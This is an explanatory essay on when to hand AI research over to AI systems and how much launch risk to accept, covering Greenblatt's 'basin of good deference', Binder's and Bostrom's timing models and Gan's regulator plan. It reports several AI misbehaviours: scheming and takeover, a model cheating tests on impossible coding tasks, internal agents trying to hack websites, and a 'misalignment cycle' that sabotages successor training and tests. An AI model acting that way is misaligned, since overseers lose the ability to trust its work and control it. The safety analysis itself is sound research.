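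In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Greenblatt argues that the safest handoff is an early one, to systems only a bit above the minimum capability needed for safety research and strategy. Less capable systems are less likely to be "scheming", or secretly working towards aims of their own. They are also easier to oversee and would find it harder to take over. Even systems at the minimum would bring very rapid progress, since AI no smarter than the best human experts might still run more than thirty times as fast as people.

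Greenblatt hopes that the first systems, without being perfectly aligned or wise, can be good enough to make their successors better aligned and wiser than themselves. He calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but unsure how hard it would be to reach.

A lot depends on whether each generation of AI makes the next one safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first generation has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and that each generation halves the risk of the next. The chance of getting through ten generations without a catastrophe is then about 92%. If the risk stays at 4% each time, the chance falls to about 66%. If flaws build up from one generation to the next, it is lower still.

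Greenblatt tentatively gives the AI systems a better than 90% chance of managing the risks if they get a good start, even if they have a lead of only about a month. But most of his analysis assumes that the first systems aren't scheming, and he regards avoiding scheming as a large part of the difficulty. If a company had only a 70% chance of making a good start, for example, a 90% chance of success afterwards would give it a 63% chance overall.

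The systems would also have to divide their lead time between making their successors safe and making them capable enough to deal with outside threats, including other companies' AI and engineered weapons. If the safety work took three months and their lead was only one month, they would have to gain two more. Redwood Research mentions doing this by coordinating with foreign adversaries, sabotaging them, or campaigning for new policies. Sabotage would be close to a pivotal act, except that the AI would decide whether to attempt it. The racing and mistrust that worried Critch could begin as soon as other countries learned of the plan.

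Greenblatt thinks a rushed handoff would carry huge risks and that having more time would be far better. He considers a rushed handoff likely to be the best available strategy only when a company is in a great hurry and can't get more time.

### Can people check the research?

Even an AI with no hidden aims could do research that misleads everyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a sequence in which each generation of AI helps produce the evidence that the next one is safe. At each step, the people in charge need a reliable estimate of the chance that the new system is scheming. They can't test this by putting the system in a position to cause a disaster, so they have to rely on indirect evidence such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.

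Someone then has to judge what this evidence shows and how much of it is independent. If ten studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rest on the same assumption, that chance could be as high as 10%. An AI could do each study competently and still be far too confident in the conclusion it draws from them together.

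People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. Developers train AI to produce work that people approve of, so its remaining errors will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. AI may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Claude Opus 4.7, by default, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. Reviewers can catch many such failures fairly easily today, but may not be able to on harder work.

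Other sciences often recover from errors like these. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Researchers who wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe may not get the chance to correct their mistake, because of Yudkowsky's problem of the first critical try.

This objection mostly concerns r₁ rather than q. In the earlier example, the later risk is 30% without AI research and the system's own risk is 5%. Suppose the research is equally likely to be sound or misleading. Sound research lowers the later risk to 10%, while misleading research raises it to 50% because the developer launches something it would otherwise have held back. The average later risk is still 30%, so deploying the system only adds its own risk, and the chance of survival falls from 70% to 66.5%.

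One reply is that safety research by hurried people will also contain errors, and there will be much less of it. The comparison is fair if a rival is about to launch, but it doesn't help if the AI's errors produce false confidence. A better reply is to give AI the work that people can check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, found that automated researchers could reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. There may be plenty of this work. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, says there are many safety projects with clear goals and deliverables. But public benchmarks already measured the failures that Chen and colleagues studied, so their result is little evidence that AI can reduce problems that nobody knows how to measure.

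*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) makes a more basic objection to full automation. If people build an AI to do all the remaining alignment research, building that AI is the last alignment work they do, and afterwards the AI is either aligned or it isn't. The paper considers some automated alignment work better than none if developers are going to let AI improve itself anyway, but it calls relying on that work for safety a "Hail Mary". Greenblatt's basin partly answers this objection because it allows the first system to be imperfect, but people would still have to judge whether the system was good enough before handing the research over to it.

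### Are the useful systems already dangerous?

An AI that understands how to align its successor may also understand how to misalign it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes a "misalignment cycle" in which a misaligned AI interferes with its successor's training and sabotages the tests that should reveal the problem. Each generation then inherits the misalignment and is more capable than the last.

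The usual reply is that danger depends on what people let an AI do as well as on what it could do. A company can let an AI help with experiments while keeping control of training, security and launch decisions. It can also hand over only some tasks, for example if its AI does good research but has poor strategic judgement. I see no reason in principle why an AI couldn't be useful at this stage without being able to take over, but the stage may be short, and the company would have to recognise when it was ending.

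That could be difficult. According to Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research, standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Companies' internal AI agents have also tried to hack government websites and other companies. These incidents make it hard to assume that q is negligible for the more capable systems a full handoff requires, though they don't show that current systems could take over.

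The condition for deployment also assumes that somebody compares the risks and decides. Handoff may instead happen gradually, as companies automate whichever human task is slowing them down. Pistillo and colleagues divide the handoff into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Anthropic's AI now writes more than 90% of the code that the company merges. In August 2026 it led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still set the broad direction and make the most consequential decisions, but AI companies expect to be able to complete the handoff between 2027 and 2028.

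Automated monitors already do much of the work of reviewing AI activity. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, they pick out suspicious records, and people look at about 50 records a week out of an estimated 50 to 100 million. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions that only people may make, and to test whether those people would reject a deliberately flawed proposal from an AI. Researchers have run similar tests on the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

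## Deploying when waiting adds more risk than it removes

Reviewers who knew exactly how dangerous a system was would still have to decide how much danger to accept. One approach is to consider only humanity's long-run survival. On this view, the right time to deploy is the one that gives humanity the highest probability of surviving, and the acceptable risk is whatever risk remains at that time.

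### Why delay alone costs so little

This answer rests on the impersonal view, which counts both people alive now and people who would exist only if humanity survives. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that if each of the roughly 10^13 stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them would lose the potential for more than ten trillion lives.

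Bostrom concluded that this argument favors reducing risk over developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could delay settling them by decades at most. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, which is as bad as a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of losing all of it. Bostrom therefore reduced the utilitarian's goal to "Minimize existential risk!" He noted that someone who counts only existing people would have to put more weight on speed, because those people are dying in the meantime.

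The estimate that reducing risk by one percentage point justifies ten million years of delay depends on a very long future, which requires later risk to be low, as the *Summary* of Thorstad's work points out. If a yearly hazard of 0.1% continued forever, humanity could expect to last about 1,000 more years, and the same reduction would justify about ten years of delay.

The exchange rate also applies only if the delay itself is safe. Waiting a century would sacrifice almost no settlement, but at a risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe during that century is about 10%. To minimise existential risk, a decision-maker has to compare that risk with the risk of launching sooner.

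### Binder's model

Damon Binder published a simple model of this comparison in 2021. In it, humanity faces a constant background hazard, d, until it launches a superintelligence, which it can do at any time. A successful launch ends the danger and lets humanity achieve its full potential, while a failed one causes extinction. Binder treats all successes as equally good and leaves out fates worse than extinction, so the only choice is when to launch.

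The chance of surviving the first t years is e^(−dt), which is almost the same as (1 − d)^t when d is small. Binder assumes that safety work reduces the transition risk, r, at a steady proportional rate, s. After t years the transition risk is

r(t) = r(0) × e^(−st).

The chance of success, which again means surviving both the wait and the launch, is

P(t) = e^(−dt) × [1 − r(t)].

Differentiating this shows how the chance of success changes as the wait gets longer:

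P′(t) = e^(−dt) × [s × r(t) − d × (1 − r(t))].

The first term in the brackets is the transition risk that further safety work removes. The second is the chance that a background catastrophe strikes when the launch would have succeeded. Waiting helps as long as the first term is larger. Setting the two equal gives the greatest risk worth accepting:

r* = d / (d + s).

Bostrom (2026) explains this result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by saying that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. This agrees with the formula if "safety" means the chance of a successful launch, 1 − r, which grows at the proportional rate s × r / (1 − r). It doesn't mean launching when s equals d, since both are constants in this version of the model and would normally never be equal.

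If safety work reduces the transition risk by 10% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the greatest acceptable risk is about 1%. At that level, waiting another year would remove about 0.1 percentage points of transition risk and add about the same amount of background risk. If the background hazard is instead 1% a year, the greatest acceptable risk is about 9%. The table shows the results for a system that starts with a 20% transition risk, and so has an 80% chance of success if launched immediately.

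| Background hazard, d | Safety progress, s | Greatest acceptable risk, r* | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 2.0% | 46 years | 93.6% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 30 years | 96.1% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% | 18 years | 97.7% |
| 1% | 5% | 16.7% | 4 years | 80.3% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.1% | 8 years | 84.0% |
| 1% | 20% | 4.8% | 7 years | 88.6% |

Faster safety progress lowers the level of risk worth accepting at launch, because another year of work would remove more of that risk. When progress is slow, waiting helps less, and a decision-maker has to settle for a more dangerous launch.

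A government that misjudges the background hazard can wait too long or launch too soon. If it waits 30 years because it thinks the hazard is 0.1% when it is really 1%, its chance of success is about 73%, which is lower than if it had launched immediately. If it makes the opposite mistake and launches after eight years, its chance is about 90% instead of 96%.

Binder also derived a limit on how long to wait that doesn't depend on the rate of safety progress. If launching now has an 80% chance of success, waiting can't be worthwhile once the background hazard alone has reduced the chance of survival to 80%. A hazard of 0.1% a year takes about 223 years to do that, and a hazard of 1% takes about 22. By the same reasoning, if the hazard never falls below some positive level, humanity should eventually launch a system no matter how dangerous it is, because otherwise extinction is certain.

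This last conclusion assumes that launching is the only way to escape the risk. In Ord's example of a steadily shrinking risk, the total risk over all time is only about 10%. If reaching that situation counted as success, any launch with more than a 10% risk would be worse than never launching.

### Changing hazards and stubborn risks

The background hazard is unlikely to stay constant while developers wait. Bostrom, like Hendrycks and his co-authors, worries that AI could make the world more dangerous in the meantime. Suppose the hazard is 0.1% a year for ten years and then rises to 1%. With a starting transition risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best time to launch is now year ten, when the transition risk is still 7.4%.

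The hazard could also fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that once any risky technology exists, halting development isn't safe, and further development can reduce risk by bringing protective technologies sooner. If the hazard is 1% now but will fall to 0.1% in ten years, following Binder's rule means launching in year eight, with an 84% chance of success. Waiting until year 30 would raise that chance to about 88%. The rule fails here because it compares each date only with the dates just before and after it, a limitation Binder noted.

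Only the hazard that a successful launch would remove should count towards d. If a launch would remove half of a total hazard of 1% a year, the highest acceptable risk falls from 9% to just under 5%.

The formula is even more sensitive to the assumption that safety work can bring the transition risk down towards zero. Suppose that some risk, f, remains however long people work, and that only the rest shrinks at rate s. The greatest acceptable risk becomes

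r* = (d + s × f) / (d + s).

If f is 5%, the answer in the main example rises from 1% to 5.9%. The best wait only falls from 30 years to about 28, because most of the removable risk disappears on the same schedule. The 1% figure therefore depends on the assumption that waiting can remove nearly all the danger. Someone who adopted it as a fixed limit would wait forever if waiting could not remove 5% of the risk.

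Safety progress might also come in bursts. Bostrom expects moderate progress before AGI, several weeks or months of very rapid progress once researchers can study the real system, and then a gradual slowdown. During the rapid stretch, almost any launch would be premature because waiting would reduce the risk so quickly. Once progress slows, the acceptable risk rises again, so it could be worth launching a system that had improved only a little since it was held back.

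Binder's decision-maker chooses one date in advance, but people can look at the evidence as they go. Bostrom models a developer who tests its system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and launches or waits depending on the results. This approach does better than a fixed date because the developer launches sooner if the system passes and later if it keeps failing. But the tests in his model can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. A developer with similar tests couldn't tell whether its system had reached a 9% limit, let alone a 1% limit.

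The assumption of a single, all-or-nothing launch also fits poorly with a gradual handoff, in which each new generation of AI adds its own risk. In that case, the limit in Binder's model has to apply to the combined risk of all the generations.

### When a safety technique makes things worse

Binder's most troubling result comes from dropping the assumption of a single decision-maker. A government that fears nuclear war cares about its own destruction, which much of humanity might survive. Its background hazard could be close to 1% a year even in fairly peaceful times, while humanity's is 0.1%. The government would then deploy transformative AI once the transition risk fell to 9%, although humanity would do better to wait until it fell to 1%.

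Between those two limits, publishing a safety technique can increase the total risk. Suppose the transition risk is 12%, and in two years a treaty will stop the government from launching on its own. Ordinary safety progress alone reduces the risk to 9.8% by then, which is still above the government's limit, so it doesn't launch. The world can then wait until the risk is 1%, and the total chance of catastrophe, including the risk during the wait, is about 3%. If someone instead publishes a technique that immediately reduces the risk to 8%, the government launches at once, and the chance of catastrophe is 8%.

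This example depends on the treaty. Without it, the government would reach its 9% limit in less than three years anyway, and the technique would make its launch slightly safer. So Binder's warning is a reason for researchers to hold back a technique only if, without that technique, something would have stopped the reckless party from launching.

Economists use the term "risk compensation" for this kind of response, in which people given better protection take more risks. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that it may already have happened in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly, makes AI more reliable and may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable models. It is hard to know what they would have released without this technique. According to *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for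 AI Governance*, worrying forms of risk compensation can occur without competition, but competition often makes them worse.

*AI Safety* (2024) makes a more sweeping argument, comparing safety measures to chalk for a rock climber. The chalk improves her grip, so she climbs higher before she falls, and the fall does more damage. A safety measure could likewise postpone an AI system's first failure until the system is more powerful. This argument assumes that the system will eventually fail. If safety work has a good chance of preventing the disaster altogether, as Binder assumes, it does more than delay failure.

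When several developers are competing, the one willing to accept the most risk tends to decide when to deploy for everyone. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence about how people behave in such a race. Participants often chose unsafe development because it was faster and paid better, even when the private risk could be as high as 90%. They were playing a game, though, and heads of government might behave differently if their countries were at risk.

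Self-interest can favour pausing over racing. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), pausing becomes a state's best response once the risk of catastrophe passes a threshold, which depends on the gap in capability between the rivals. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a state that is behind won't use a risky technology before it catches up if it isn't very capable or if the rivalry is only moderately hostile. Both results fit Binder's reasoning, since even his frightened government waits while the risk is above 9%. But a pause based on self-interest may end too soon for everybody else.

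### When nobody knows how well safety research works

Binder's formula requires a value for s, which nobody has measured. In the preprint *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers what a regulator could promise without knowing s. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and then checked the output.

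Gan's regulator promises to cap the monthly hazard from AI and never to delay a capability milestone by more than 12 months, so that a rival can't overtake. The numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. At full speed, AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way.

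Without any new safety knowledge, running the final system would carry a hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve the hazard almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, a laboratory that devotes all its computing power to safety needs 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. The deadline is 30 months, the original 18 plus 12. If research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the halvings take longer than 30 months and no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

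That calculation leaves no computing power for building the AI. In Gan's practical plan, the laboratory spends the first year entirely on safety research and then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so following the path takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. The plan works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe.

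Under this plan, customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator could be sure that research was at least as productive as Gan assumes, it could choose a plan with seven and a half months of pure safety research, and customers would lose only about 4%.

The ceiling alone does not ensure a low total risk. It is 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or about 5% a month combined. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%, slightly higher than at full speed. Gan's plan has a much lower total risk because the hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time. A regulator who wants a low total risk should therefore limit the total as well as the monthly rate.

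Gan's test for whether to pause for another month is a version of Binder's comparison. It compares the future hazard that a month of research would remove with the hazard of waiting that month. At the start of the scenario, with the usual amount of safety research, the hazard removed is about fifty times the hazard of waiting. After about month 16, the hazard of waiting is larger, because the system already in use is dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer. Because the danger of waiting comes from the laboratory's own system, rather than from the world outside the launch as in Binder's model, an early pause is much more valuable than a late one.

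If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from the beginning to month nine. Waiting until then reduces the chance of catastrophe by only about three percentage points more than pausing immediately. It also risks exceeding the ceiling before the pause begins.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development can be harmful. In Gan's scenario, cutting the share of computing power that goes to capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous system. A complete pause for the first year lowers the chance by almost five points even if safety research achieves nothing, because computing power accumulates during the pause and the laboratory later passes through the most dangerous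 levels faster. This result depends on Gan's assumption that each step is no more dangerous when taken quickly. If haste causes mistakes, the pause could raise the chance of catastrophe instead.

Many people would dispute the 75% starting risk. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the risk of takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5–10%. The productivity thresholds of 57% and 69% stay the same at these lower risks only because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. With a fixed ceiling, a less dangerous system would need fewer halvings, and the promises would be easier to keep.

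The assumed productivity of safety research is harder to defend. Gan derived it from the AI Futures Project's guess that the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 40% if outside assessors capped each company's risk. Gan treated that regime as equivalent to a year's pause. To rely on the practical plan, a regulator would have to show that safety research is at least 69% as productive as this guess implies. The regulator would also need assessors who could measure the monthly hazard and a laboratory that obeyed the rules.

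## Accepting high risk for the sake of people alive today

In Binder's model, the only harm from delay is the chance that a catastrophe strikes while humanity waits. The model leaves out ordinary deaths, which number about 170,000 a day. Someone who cares only about people alive now would count those deaths too, and might accept a much more dangerous launch in the hope of preventing them.

This is the person-affecting view. Bostrom worked out its consequences in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026). He compares launching superintelligence to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. The patient is unlikely to die on any particular day, but can expect to live only a few more months. An operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he gains many years of better health. Whether and when he should have it depends on how risky it is, how fast surgeons are improving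 and how long he can wait.

Bostrom thinks it is misleading to compare building AGI to Russian roulette, as other writers have, because somebody who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas people who never build superintelligence will still die of other causes. He hopes superintelligence would cure diseases, reverse ageing and help prevent wars and pandemics.

Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations to a later paper, which he says he might never write. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether people live in a simulation and whether digital minds have moral status, though he thinks they matter. He treats the launch as a single event but accepts that the real process would probably be more gradual.

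### Launching now or never

In the simplest version of the argument, humanity must launch superintelligence immediately or never. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, and m₁ the yearly chance after a successful launch. If the yearly chance stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by that chance, so a chance of 1 in 40 gives 40 years. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after the launch.

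Without a launch, each person can expect q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years. A successful launch gives q₁/m₁, and a failed one gives nothing because it kills everyone at once. If r is the risk of failure, launching is better when

(1 − r) × q₁/m₁ > q₀/m₀,

which rearranges to

r < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Bostrom puts remaining life expectancy at 40 years, roughly the difference between world life expectancy at birth and the median age. He assumes that after a successful launch everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching then increases life expectancy as long as the risk is below 97%. If a successful launch only raised life expectancy to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. If quality of life also doubled, launching would increase quality-adjusted life expectancy at risks below 98.6% and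 66.7%, respectively.

These limits apply only to a choice between now and never. A patient with no other hope might be right to choose an operation with a 90% death rate, but he should wait a month if a much better surgeon will be available by then.

### How long to wait

The next model allows for waiting. As in Binder's model, safety work reduces the transition risk, r(t), at a steady rate s. If the launch happens after t years, a person alive today can expect to live for

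E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × [1 − r(t)] / m₁

more years. The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the years she would gain.

Bostrom differentiates this to find the best launch date. He doesn't print the corresponding limit on risk for this version of the model, but it follows from the same calculation:

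r* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s).

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the limit is about 19%. The formula is almost the same as Binder's d / (d + s), but it uses a person's yearly chance of dying instead of humanity's yearly chance of extinction. The extra m₁ accounts for deaths that would still occur after a successful launch. Personal mortality in the model is 2.5% a year, 25 times the 0.1% background hazard in the earlier example, which is why the acceptable risk rises from about 1% to about 19%. At 19%, another year of safety work would remove about two percentage points of risk, but about 2% of people would die during that year who would otherwise have been saved by a successful launch.

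The table's limits come from this formula, and its waits come from Bostrom's results. The two are consistent, since he recommends waiting only when the starting risk is above the limit.

| Yearly fall in risk | Greatest acceptable risk | Wait if risk starts at 5% | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
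| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

One of his other entries looks like a misprint. For a 95% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, he lists a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives about 31.

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour a fairly early launch, because very fast progress soon makes the system safe and very slow progress means that waiting achieves little. The wait is longest when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but not negligible.

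Some readers objected that 1,400 years is arbitrary. Raising it to a million years would increase the 19% limit by only about half a percentage point. Lowering it to 60 years would reduce the limit to about 6%.

The assumption about deaths before the launch matters more. A 2.5% annual death rate among the world's roughly eight billion people would mean 200 million deaths a year, but the real figure, at 170,000 a day, is about 62 million. The model's average remaining lifespan is about right, but its constant death rate implies too many early deaths, since most people with 40 years left won't die until they are old. With the real death rate, the limit would start at about 6% and rise as today's population aged. People facing a 20% risk would then wait around a decade, rather than eight months.

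### Impatience, quality of life and caution

So far, a year of life in the distant future has counted as much as next year. With a discount rate of 3%, each year counts about 3% less than the one before. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is then worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years about 18. The highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch, if the alternative is never launching, therefore falls from 97% to 44%. The 97% figure looks fragile because it depends on people caring as much about their lives a thousand years from now as about next year.

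Discounting makes an especially large difference when safety progress is slow. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the optimal choice in Bostrom's model without discounting is to launch immediately. With a 3% discount rate, it is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching immediately is optimal again.

With a 3% discount rate and 10% yearly safety progress, the highest acceptable risk never exceeds about 34%, however good life after the launch would be, because the better that life is, the more people gain from improving their chance of reaching it. If life after the launch would be much better, a higher discount rate can also shorten the wait instead of lengthening it. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If quality of life stays the same, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5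 years. If quality doubles, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

People may also value extra years less when they already expect many. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. Bostrom models this by giving x quality-adjusted years of life a utility of x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), where γ measures aversion to risk. He takes γ = 0.26 from health economics. Doubling a lifespan then multiplies its utility by about 1.67, so a person would accept a gamble with these outcomes only if her chance of survival was above 60%.

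The next table adds these changes one at a time, with the risk falling by 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Wait if risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, same quality of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.4 years |
| Life after launch also twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 12.8 years |
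| Aversion to risk added | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.1 years |

With all of these changes, people who faced an initial risk of 50% or more would launch when it had fallen to about 21%. If safety progress were 50% a year, they would wait until the risk was about 4%, and if progress were 1% a year, they would launch at a risk of 48–60%. The rate of safety progress therefore affects the acceptable risk more than the other adjustments do, at least over the ranges in the paper. Stronger risk aversion could change this, and the results of Charles Jones's models of AI and economic growth are highly sensitive to risk aversion.

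### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the calculations so far, the risk falls at a constant rate. But Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can study AGI and use it in their own work. To model this, he assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for 3.6 months, then 25% a year for one year, then 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The first two phases cut the risk almost in half in about 16 months.

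If AGI existed today and launching it carried a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years. With an 80% risk, it would be 6.3 years. If AGI were instead five years away and safety work cut the risk by 10% a year until then, the best pauses would be 3.6 months and three years.

These answers depend largely on when the assumed phases begin and end. Across eight scenarios and seven levels of starting risk, a pause is optimal in the model in 44 cases. In 32 of them, the pause ends exactly when one of the phases does, after 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. If rapid progress lasted three years instead of one, many of the optimal pauses would be longer.

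Bostrom then lets people choose how quickly to reach AGI as well as how long to pause. With a 20% starting risk, the best plan is always to get AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, whether AGI would otherwise take five, ten or twenty years. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then taking time before deploying it fully. At higher starting risks, hurrying is sometimes a mistake. If AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 80%, the best plan is to take all five years and then pause for two or three more.

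Hurrying can greatly increase the risk at launch. Suppose the starting risk is 20%, AGI is twenty years away and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year in the meantime. On the normal schedule, the risk at launch would be about 2.4%. If people hurry and then pause for 16 months, it would be about 10%. Hurrying is still the better choice in the model because, over twenty years, so many people would die and so much of the benefit would be discounted.

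The plan also works only if rushing to AGI does not make the system more dangerous and the pause afterwards is safe, and neither is certain. A company in a hurry might choose a design that is harder to align, and rivals might copy or steal the system during the pause. An AI can also do harm before its developers release it, as when companies' internal agents tried to hack government websites. If each month with an undeployed AGI carries some risk, the pause should be shorter and there is less reason to rush to AGI.

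Bostrom thinks the death rate is more likely to rise than fall during the pause, because advanced AI could quickly help people make weapons or start wars, while new medicines need long clinical trials. If AGI existed today with an 80% risk, a doubled death rate would shorten the pause from 6.3 years to 2.6. If the death rate instead fell to the level he expects after a successful launch, the pause would last 18 years, or 34 years with a discount rate of 1.5%.

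Better medicine would therefore greatly weaken the case for an early launch. Suppose people expected treatments within five years that would cut age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting nine and a half years at today's death rate. Some critics object that the paper treats this as a special case and never estimates how likely it is. The objection is fair, especially since AI might help find such treatments long before anyone launches a superintelligence. A full comparison would include the chance of large medical advances without superintelligence as well as the chance of safety progress.

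### What safety tests add

Developers may not know how risky their system is. In Bostrom's testing model, the risk when AGI first exists is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. The system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe at that point. By the first test, safety work has cut the average risk by a fifth, to 40%. Passing that test lowers the developers' estimate to about 24%, and failing it raises the estimate to about 64%.

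Testing can lower or raise the risk at launch. In a scenario where AGI exists today and safety progress eventually slows to 5% a year before slowing further, Bostrom finds that tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If progress slows to 10% a year instead, tests shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. In the 10% scenario, people without tests wait a long time in case the system is very dangerous. Good test results let them launch sooner, and the lives saved by doing so outweigh the extra risk.

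The benefit also depends on developers acting on the results. If a company would launch its system even after a failed test, running the test is useful only if the failure helps the company fix the system.

### Who would want an early launch

The best launch date differs from person to person. With safety progress of 10% a year and no discounting or change in quality of life, someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should accept a launch risk of up to about 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that the model uses for people after a successful launch, so she should wait as long as the launch risk keeps falling and her own death rate stays low. She has a reason to hurry only if she wants a better life sooner or is worried about somebody else.

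Many people worry about others as well as themselves. Bostrom points out that grandparents might want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while younger people might want an earlier one for the sake of their parents. He guesses that these wishes roughly cancel out.

He also considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to somebody worse off. This generally favours an earlier launch because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose, and some can't wait for a safer attempt. He argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, even though they are younger, because their life expectancy is lower.

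Someone who thinks that about seventy years is a full life would disagree, because on that view the old have already had most of what life offers, while a failed launch would deprive the young of their share. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would favour a significantly later launch. But he thinks it appeals to people mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a successful superintelligence could remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

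That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't establish that the worst off would benefit from a launch, since they would benefit only if they received the treatments. Suppose that only one person in ten did, and everyone else lived another 40 years. Average life expectancy would still rise if the launch risk was below 77%, but nine people in ten would face that risk for no benefit to themselves. The paper doesn't examine who would receive the treatments.

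The hope of a longer life could also make the people who control AI even more willing to take risks than the frightened government in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. For example, an elderly head of government with good access to new medicine might have more reason to take those risks than almost anyone she governs.

### How a pause could backfire

Even if a pause would be desirable in theory, governments and companies might carry it out badly. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If people pause too early, they may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. If campaigners call for a pause and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to them. AI research could move to less careful companies and countries, or into the military if the rules exempt national security. States might cheat on an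 agreement, or come into conflict because they suspect others of cheating.

A long pause could also create new risks. If chips and algorithms keep improving, AI could advance explosively once the pause ends, in a world with little experience of weaker systems. Meanwhile, people would remain exposed to dangers that better AI might have reduced. Enforcement could require controls that a future government might abuse. A campaign for a pause might also lead some supporters to violence, or lead AI companies to unite against it and sideline their own safety researchers.

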